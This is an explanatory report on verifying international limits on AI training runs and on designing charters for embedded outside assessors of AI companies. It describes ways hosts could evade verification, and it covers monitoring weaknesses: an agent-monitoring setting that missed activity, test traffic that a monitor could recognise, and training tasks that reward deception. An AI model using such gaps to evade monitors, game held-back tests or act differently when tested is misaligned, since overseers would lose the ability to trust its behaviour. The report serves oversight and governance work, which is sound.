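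An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, a run at the limit takes about 700,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A data centre with 10,000 H100s could finish it in three days.

Inspectors who visited once a month could easily miss a prohibited run, so they need to account for almost all of the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for this called *compute accounting*. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done. The inspectors check whether the register is accurate, then add up the chip-hours it does not explain. If there are too few for a prohibited run, the operator's claim that it has not carried one out holds.

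A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors cannot account for 300,000 of them, the data centre passes, because a prohibited training run needs more than twice that. But after three such months the unexplained total is 900,000, which is enough for a prohibited run. To prevent the host from training the model a little at a time, the inspectors would have to carry unexplained hours forward and add them up across data centres.

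### Six ways to check the register

The host writes the register, so the inspectors need other evidence to check it against. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six "layers" of verification and argue that each one, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. The table applies the six layers to the data centre.

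| Layer | What it could show | What the host still controls | What could expose tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Which programs the chips ran | The building, and perhaps the chips' design | Power readings that do not fit the chips' log |
| Taps on the network | What data the chips exchange | The cables | Power readings too high for the recorded traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors | How much work the chips did | The electricity supply and the software | Network taps |
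| Whistleblower programmes | That a secret run exists | The staff's jobs and freedom | National intelligence |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Whom it employs and how it prepares them | Logs from the chips and the network |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, orders and purchases | How well it keeps secrets | Inspections on the ground |

Security features inside each chip would log traces of what it ran, which the inspectors could compare with the register. This could leave the smallest margin of error of the six, but inspectors would have to trust the chip. American and Chinese inspectors might each suspect that a manufacturer from the other country had built in a way to falsify the log.

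Network taps could work because a large model is trained across many chips, which must constantly send each other their results. Devices vetted by both countries would intercept this traffic and check it against the register. The host could try to bypass them with an extra cable, but the chips would then use more electricity than the recorded traffic could explain.

A power meter shows that chips are busy but not what they are calculating, so inspectors would also pick some of the declared jobs and repeat parts of them on separate computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the register would be right about those jobs. But a host could write a program that looks like ordinary work and also trains a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop tests to detect such programs.

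The other three layers rely on people. A secret training run needs engineers, and one of them may talk. Inspectors can ask several employees separately what the chips were used for on a certain night, then compare their answers with the logs. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government can threaten people in ways that a company cannot, so an engineer who reports a violation may need protection from the state as well as from an employer.

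Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres without the host country's permission. Their findings are harder to use in public because other countries can rarely check them, as in the dispute over Russia's banned cruise missile.

Six layers give much more protection if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If all six are independent, the host escapes detection only one time in 64. But one trick might defeat all three technical layers, and a small, loyal team might defeat all three that rely on people. If each group of three always failed together, the host would escape one time in four. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but this will be difficult to confirm until somebody has built them and tried to cheat.

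### Why inspectors on site can replace missing technology

Most of the technical layers do not work well enough yet. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could circumvent them until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development, but argued that more physical access could often make up for this.

Rival states could verify where AI chips are with either a high-tech or a low-tech method. In the high-tech method, each chip would exchange signed messages with servers around the world, and the response times would reveal its approximate location. This requires a secret key inside the chip that even a government's engineers cannot extract, because with the key they could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In the low-tech method, inspectors would visit the data centre, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure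 none leaves. The inspectors don't have to trust the chip, and according to Scher and Thiergart they could start immediately.

Physical access also makes it possible to limit what the chips can do, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A chatbot would still work, because text needs little bandwidth. A connection of one megabyte per second can carry more than 100,000 words each second.

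Training one model across several groups would be very slow. If the model has 100 billion weights, the groups might have to exchange about 200 gigabytes after each training step, which would take more than two days over that connection. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take over 60 years. Inspectors would only need to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

However, this method works better for higher limits. One group of 128 H100s, working alone, could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 calculations in seven to eight months. If the limit were a hundred times higher, the same group would need about 62 years. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, which would weaken the method.

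The simplest check is to turn the chips off. The MIRI draft would require this where inspectors could not otherwise get enough assurance about how the host was using them. A camera and a power meter can show that a rack of chips is off without revealing anything about the software. The host would lose the use of expensive equipment, so it would have a strong reason to help develop a better check.

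| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible now, with access to the building |
| Confirming that chips are switched off | Possible now, with access to the building |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
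| A secure processor attached to each chip | One version might take less than two years to design and test, by a 2024 estimate |
| Network taps and sensors that can verify the register | Needs more research, and computers that both sides trust |
| Chips that can prove what they ran, even to a hostile state | Needs more research, and probably new chips |

### How to inspect without learning secrets

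Inspectors with physical access to a data centre could steal model weights and training code. The weights would give a rival the product of a very expensive training run, and the code would help it build the next model. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to protect this information against a government. Inspectors need more physical access when verification technology is less mature, which increases the risk to the host.

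*Managed access*, the kind of compromise that Brazil and the IAEA reached over hidden centrifuges, could resolve part of this. Before the inspectors arrive, the host would turn off screens and cover equipment unrelated to the claim. The inspectors would choose racks at random, count the chips, examine the cables and read the power meters. They would do all of this without an account on the host's computers.

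Checking the register is more delicate. Each day the host could file a hash of the code and data behind every job it ran, so that it could not change them later. The inspectors would then choose a few jobs to rerun on a small set of computers that both countries guard and neither can enter alone. From the reruns, they would learn only whether the results matched. The host would reveal how many chips it has and how busy they are, which a rival might find useful, but not how its models work.

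The host might also fear that the inspectors' own devices were spying on it. To address this, the inspectors could bring ten identical devices. The host would choose one at random for installation and take the other nine apart. If the inspectors had tampered with only one, the host would have a 90% chance of finding it.

As at Votkinsk, rivals will find it easier to agree on inspections if inspectors have a narrow question to answer. To check a limit on the size of a training run, inspectors only need to measure how much computation the chips did, but to check a rule that a model must be safe, they would need to examine the model itself.

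The rule that is easier to check may also do less to prevent harm. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of calculations, so in a few years a model under the limit may be more dangerous than one above it today. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification shows only whether a country followed the technical rule, and that choosing a rule that reduces the danger is a separate problem. MIRI proposes restricting some AI research as well, but inspectors would find it much harder to monitor researchers' new ideas than a building full of chips.

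Verification tools also create new risks for the host. A device that can confirm what a chip is doing might also be able to stop the chip, which would let a rival shut down data centres during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of this power.

### Hidden chips and scattered training

Inspectors could inspect the declared data centres properly while the host trained a forbidden model somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centres may be hard to find, so they would track the chips from the factory onward. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so tracking chips is easier than watching every building that uses a lot of power.

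However, the count has to be very accurate. Suppose a country has a million chips like the H100 and inspectors find 98% of them. The missing 20,000 could complete a prohibited run in about 35 hours. Many chips are already in use, and nobody tracked all of them from the factory. In November 2026 the American government was investigating possible chip smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

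Inspectors who know where a chip is may still not know who is using it. Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which the US Commerce Department tried to restrict that month (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). An inspectorate that counted only the chips inside China would miss this, so other countries would have to join the agreement or at least report who their data centres' customers are.

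A host could also spread its training over many small sites. The MIRI draft bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A group of 16 would need almost five years to complete a prohibited run, but only 18 days to pass the lower threshold, above which runs need approval. A hundred of these groups would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices. Together they could complete the prohibited run in 18 days if they were as efficient as a single data centre. Their slower connections would probably make them less efficient, but even at a fifth of the efficiency they would need only three months.

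Training AI across a hundred secret sites would require people to install, connect and repair the machines, and any of them could reveal it. National intelligence and whistleblowers are therefore probably better than inspections at exposing such training. The threat of a surprise inspection may help, but governments may be as reluctant to ask for one as they have been under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

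Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computations that use thousands of chips for months. This keeps inspectors away from universities and small companies, but the six layers would not catch a dangerous model trained with much less computing power.

### Would either government agree?

The largest obstacle is political. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement, but according to the MIRI draft, the will for one does not yet exist. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", although he announced some "joint guardrails" with China (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

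Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Inspections would cost far less than that, but a ban on large training runs could cost American companies a great deal.

The two countries are also less evenly matched than Brazil and Argentina were, which makes reciprocity harder. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have more to learn than American inspectors in a Chinese one. The United States would also be giving up a lead, as the MIRI draft concedes.

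The stronger side still has some reasons to agree. A limit that binds only one country would not protect either from a dangerous model, and a government that expects to lose its lead may prefer to negotiate while it still has one. Baker and colleagues add that American companies might be able to sell more advanced chips if the United States could verify their use. It restricts sales to more than a dozen countries because it cannot tell how buyers will use the chips.

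A serious accident could also change governments' minds quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated more closely on nuclear weapons. But if two governments suddenly wanted an agreement, they could use only the verification methods that were ready. This is a good reason to fund research and trial inspections now, even if a treaty seems unlikely. In a trial, a company could volunteer one data centre, and outside experts could try to cheat the inspectors.

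### Testing in parallel

More modestly, each country could test its own models and tell the other what it found. The two governments could agree on a list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and on how to test for them. No inspector would cross a border, and neither side would have to reveal its models' weights. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could be a first step toward this.

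Each government would still be reporting on its own systems. It could leave out its most dangerous model, test a weaker version or report a false score. Even if both countries truthfully reported passing results, neither could tell the other's report from a well-prepared lie. The exchange would be most useful where the two governments share an interest. Neither wants terrorists to get help from a chatbot, for example, so each might fix a weakness that the other's tests had revealed.

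Each side can check some of the other's claims without its help. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights, as METR did with DeepSeek's, and repeat the tests. This would let the United States check China's reports on many Chinese models, but China could not do the same with most of the leading American models, which are available only through their developers' own services. Neither country could check a model that the other kept secret.

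OpenAI has supported the idea of an international body, led by the United States, that would include China. It could start with shared tests and move on to inspections once the methods improve. But China would have little reason to open its data centres to a body controlled by its main rival. The MIRI draft would instead begin with an executive council of the two countries, which gives China more reason to join. A council of two can deadlock, as the evenly divided commission in Korea did, so the draft also supports each country's independent efforts to verify the other's compliance.

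## What should a joint body's charter say about access?

In September 2026, three groups set out terms for outside assessors working inside AI companies. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, divided the design of an assessment into seven questions: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, which terms to agree in advance, what to publish, and whom to tell about serious problems. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with five conditions and more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Apollo Research published principles that centre on testing a developer's claims and reporting the results publicly.

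All three groups want assessors to have roughly the same access as a company's own employees. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the GovAI paper's authors also signed the letter, and many signatories, like Apollo's staff, assess AI systems for a living.

### Where the three sets of terms differ

| | Charnock and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
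| Scope | At least agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security, and model alignment | AI systems, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguards | Specific claims about safety |
| Duration | Continuous, with shorter reviews as a stopgap | Not specified | Persistent access, but four months in its OpenAI pilot |
| Funding | No significant commercial ties, and no pay that depends on findings | The same, plus funding that survives an unflattering report | Staff with a financial interest in a company sit out its evaluation |
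| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter | Methods, findings, evidence and terms of access | Public reports, two of them in the pilot |
| Redaction | Narrow, and assessors state whether it affects their conclusions | A time-limited process with five permitted grounds | In the pilot, OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and Apollo can explain the effect |
| Escalation | A senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body | Direct contact with the board | In the pilot, OpenAI's procedure for disputes |

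Apollo's focus on claims gives assessors a question they can answer, much as the inspectors at Votkinsk only had to rule out one kind of missile. But the developer decides which claims to make, so assessors may never look for a danger it has overlooked. Charnock and colleagues treat their three areas as a minimum and want later assessments to be broad enough to find "unknown unknowns". A charter could list the claims and reserve, say, a fifth of the assessors' time for their own questions.

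Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence because companies change their models, tools and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Current practice is far from this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week stay.

The letter's strictest conditions concern money. It allows a company to pay its assessors if the fee doesn't depend on what they find, but rules out other significant business between them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The joint group seems to disqualify Accenture under the letter's conditions.

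The letter's five grounds for redaction are intellectual property, customers' information, individual privacy, security, and public safety. The intellectual property ground could cover much of the evidence about how a company trains its models, so readers need to know what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the OpenAI agreement.

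Charnock and colleagues would first send findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, and take only serious or unresolved ones to the board. The letter asks for prompt and unfiltered contact with the board from the start. The letter's approach seems safer, because the senior employee may be responsible for the safeguard that failed. Charnock and colleagues also want a route to government, but expect it will be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary.

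Neither the paper nor the letter has much on what should happen when a company refuses a request for access. Charnock and colleagues want the company to give its reason, but their recommendations include no deadline for answering and no penalty for refusing. Older inspection agreements are more helpful on both points.

### Choosing sites, samples and dates

The body should choose what it examines, at random if it wishes, from a complete list that the host keeps up to date. Otherwise the host can steer every visit to a site with no problems. A random draw may select customers' data or an unrelated secret, so the charter can let the host mask such details while the body's staff watch, but it should not let the host substitute another item. Sampling also limits the risk of exposing secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that the tasks a company uses to train its models are mainly sensitive in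 bulk, so a small sample reveals relatively little.

A host can still leave things off the list, so the body needs a second record to compare the list with. One option is the bills for computing power, because an unlisted training run still uses chips.

The timing of assessments matters too. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies that commission assessments case by case may do so when they expect good results, and a predictable schedule gives them time to prepare. Unannounced visits avoid both problems, but the host needs time to vet people and set up equipment. The host can do this months ahead for a large pool of assessors, without knowing the date of the visit or which assessors will come.

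### Deadlines after which silence is a refusal

In eastern Ukraine, guards could keep a road closed for months without formally refusing anyone. If the charter sets a deadline for granting access, the body can report this kind of delay as a refusal.

Honest hosts will sometimes miss a deadline because a record is hard to find. Charnock and colleagues add that granting new access too quickly may expose sensitive systems before safeguards are in place. The charter can set a short deadline for anything on the list and a longer one for everything else, with one extension if the host gives a written reason. In the meantime, the host should have to preserve the evidence. The INF Treaty similarly barred missiles from leaving a site while inspectors were on their way.

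### The body's own transport, devices and communications

Eritrea crippled a UN mission by grounding its helicopters and cutting off its fuel. A truce body should have its own vehicles and radios, the right to use them, and enough reserve fuel to keep working for several weeks during a dispute.

For AI assessors, the equivalents are laptops, accounts and computing power. If assessors work only on the company's machines, the company can see which files they open and which tests they are preparing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, for example to protect test questions they have held back. A developer that saw those questions could train its model to answer them.

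Companies have good reason to keep outsiders' laptops off their networks, and Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices and activity logs. A reasonable compromise would be to have assessors use two machines. They would read company data on the company's machine, and use their own machine, which would never connect to the company's network, to design tests and contact colleagues. The activity log could be kept in a store that neither side can open alone, like the one for the INF inspectors' equipment, and the two sides would open it only if the company suspected a breach.

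Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers tag assessors' test traffic to filter out false alarms. This would avoid disrupting real work, but a monitoring system that can read the tag can also identify which activity is a test. Giving the list of tests to a security officer outside the monitoring team would be safer.

### Private interviews and protection for staff who talk

Assessors should choose whom they interview and speak to them alone, because a host that picks the interviewees can offer people who know little or have rehearsed their answers. In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo can suggest interviewees but OpenAI selects them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

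Private interviews have drawbacks for the host. They take staff time, an engineer may accidentally reveal an unrelated secret, and a resentful employee may make a false accusation. The charter can limit interviews to agreed subjects. It can also require the body to find other evidence before it publishes an employee's claim as fact.

Employees also need to believe that talking to assessors is safe. The letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations and protects assessors from retaliation, but it has no matching protection for the employees they talk to. One safeguard is to interview many people, some of them chosen at random. If assessors interview 30 employees, a damaging detail in a report is harder to trace to any one of them.

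Another safeguard is an outside arbiter who reviews any dismissal or demotion of an interviewee within a year. The employer could still dismiss someone for a real breach, but it would have to show the arbiter its evidence. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an arbiter could have told assessors whether the company had proper grounds, without publishing the details.

### A public log of refusals and redactions

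Without a log, outsiders may mistake a partial inspection for a complete one. A host will worry that the log could embarrass it or reveal a secret, so each entry should describe the gap in access but leave out the withheld content. An entry might read, "Request 14: training records. Refused on security grounds for 12 days. Claim 3 remains unverified." The host can add a short reply. If an entry would point attackers to an open security hole, the body can publish the date and the reason for refusal immediately, and the rest after the hole is fixed.

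The log should also list places and systems the body has stopped asking to see, like the closed roads that patrols in Ukraine stopped trying to use.

AI companies have accepted part of this idea. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI said evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

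### Votes and dissents

A unanimity rule lets the host's ally block every finding, and majority voting does not help if the members split evenly, as they did in Korea. The charter should therefore let any member open an investigation and publish a signed opinion if the body cannot agree.

A host may fear that a hostile majority, or even one hostile member, will use this freedom against it. Publishing the dissents and the host's reply in the same document as the finding would help by showing readers that the body was split. The letter similarly proposes that AI companies admit several organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ.

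### Funding that the host cannot cut

Assessors who hope for more work from a company have a reason to soften their findings, so the host could pay for the whole term in advance, into a fund that someone else controls. The fund should also cover computing power, which OpenAI gave METR and Redwood for free.

The host would lose its usual remedy against a bad supplier, which is to stop paying. In return, it should get an audited budget and the right to ask the fund's trustees to replace an assessor for misconduct, which would not include unfavourable findings.

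### A consequence for refusal, and a public way out

The most effective consequences for denying access take effect without a vote. Charnock and colleagues note that workers in American meat plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. A plant that shuts out its inspector therefore has to stop work. An AI company could agree not to release a model while a request about it is overdue. In a truce, the host might lose some agreed benefit, such as an easing of sanctions, until it grants access.

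Hosts will probably find this clause the hardest to accept, because a dispute over one file could delay an expensive product. The charter can limit the consequence to the model or site in question, end it as soon as the host grants access, and provide for a referee who decides disputes within days. The body should call the affected claim unverified rather than false, since hosts with nothing to hide also refuse access.

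If the refusals continue, the body needs the right to leave and explain why. Otherwise its name will lend credibility to an assessment it can no longer carry out. Leaving over a minor quarrel would be unfair to the host, so the body should give two weeks' written notice to allow time to fix the problem, and limit its statement to what happened over access.

Hosts may want their own way to end an assessment. Charnock and colleagues discuss a clause that would let a developer block the findings, as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. They accept that this might encourage companies to take part while hiding adverse results. A better clause would let the host end the assessment but not suppress evidence the body already has, and would require the body to publish a list of its unanswered requests.

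### Rewriting a weak clause

Consider a charter that provides only that "the host shall provide appropriate access". The 1973 agreement on Vietnam had a similar weakness, because it promised the freedom of movement "reasonably" needed. Neither phrase settles who decides what is appropriate, how soon the host must act or what happens if it does not. An operable version might read:

1. The body may examine any place, system, model or record that bears on the claims in Annex A, and decides for itself what bears on them.
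2. The host shall give access within 24 hours to anything on the register in Annex B, and within five working days to anything else. It may extend the second deadline once, by five working days, if it gives a written reason. It shall preserve the material unchanged from the moment of the request.
3. The host may object only to protect customers' data, legally privileged documents, or a specific secret or security measure. Before the deadline, it shall identify the material in writing and offer another way to answer the same question. The body decides whether the offer is sufficient.
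4. The body chooses whom to interview and may speak to them alone. The host shall make them available within three working days.
5. A host that misses a deadline, answers only in part or makes an insufficient offer has refused. The body shall enter the refusal in the public log within two working days and report the affected claim as unverified. If the refusal lasts ten working days, the body shall inform the host's board and the authority named in Annex C.

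Suppose an AI company has 2,000 training tasks on its register and claims that none of them rewards a model for deceiving people. Assessors draw 50 at random and ask for the full records and an interview with the engineer who wrote the automatic graders. The company replies that the records are sensitive and that its security team will look into the request. Meanwhile, it offers a meeting with its head of safety. Under the weak clause, the company can argue that this is appropriate access, and the assessors cannot point to a breach.

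Under the new clause, the company cannot withhold material just by citing security in general terms. It has until Tuesday morning to name the sensitive material and offer another way to check it. If it identified 15 tasks that describe cyberattack methods and offered to show them on a locked computer, the assessors would probably accept.

If the company sends 35 records and doesn't mention the other 15, it has refused. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 tasks reward deception. A random draw of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. But a company that can withhold any 15 records will withhold the bad ones, so the assessors would learn almost nothing from 35 clean records.

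The assessors can meet the head of safety, but this does not replace the interview they asked for. If the engineer is not available by Thursday morning, this counts as the company refusing that request too, unless the engineer personally tells the assessors that he or she would rather not talk. By Thursday the public log also shows the missing records and lists the claim about training as unverified.

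The company could still lie about which records exist or leave tasks off the register. It might also refuse to sign a charter that lets assessors judge both the relevance of a request and the alternatives the company proposes. A referee with security clearance could decide those disputes instead, as long as each refused request stays logged as a refusal until the referee rules. A truce mission could use almost the same text, with roads and depots on the register and a two-hour deadline.

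### Hosts' objections

Companies' main fear is that assessors will take secrets to a competitor. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company staff observe the assessors and barring people from being embedded at one company while working at another. Observers would make private interviews impossible. The ban is more sensible if it applies to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would leave very few assessors.

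A cooling-off period would also help. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, assessors could in some respects be less likely to pass on secrets than the company's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

Security concerns justify controlling how assessors work more than they justify keeping them out. Remote testing often sends sensitive credentials over the internet, so it may be safer for assessors to work on site, on a company machine. Assessors can also delay publishing a weakness until the company fixes it, which can happen quickly. When METR found that Anthropic was not monitoring some of its AI agents' activity, the company fixed the bug in less than 24 hours.

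Giving assessors access disrupts engineers' work, since they have to set up accounts, prepare documents and answer questions. Standard contracts would reduce this disruption, as would a staff member who coordinates requests but cannot veto them. Tests on saved checkpoints can run alongside training without delaying it. An incident can be far more disruptive than an assessment. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face attack "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

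Assessment records may also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A charter can require assessors to warn the company of such demands and ask for confidential treatment. But a company that volunteers still takes a legal risk that its competitors can avoid by refusing all assessments. A law that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

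Outsiders may also misunderstand what they find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outside assessments should complement those teams' work. METR's experience at Anthropic supports the first point. METR discovered that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misclassify agents' activity and largely miss it, and it called this flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

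This objection supports longer stays and franker conversations with staff, both of which give assessors more context. Longer stays increase the risk of capture, which the NRC manages by rotating its inspectors. Charnock et al. suggest having the assessors' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings, which lets the same assessors stay in place. The company should also get a week or two to correct factual errors before publication, but no right to approve the conclusions.
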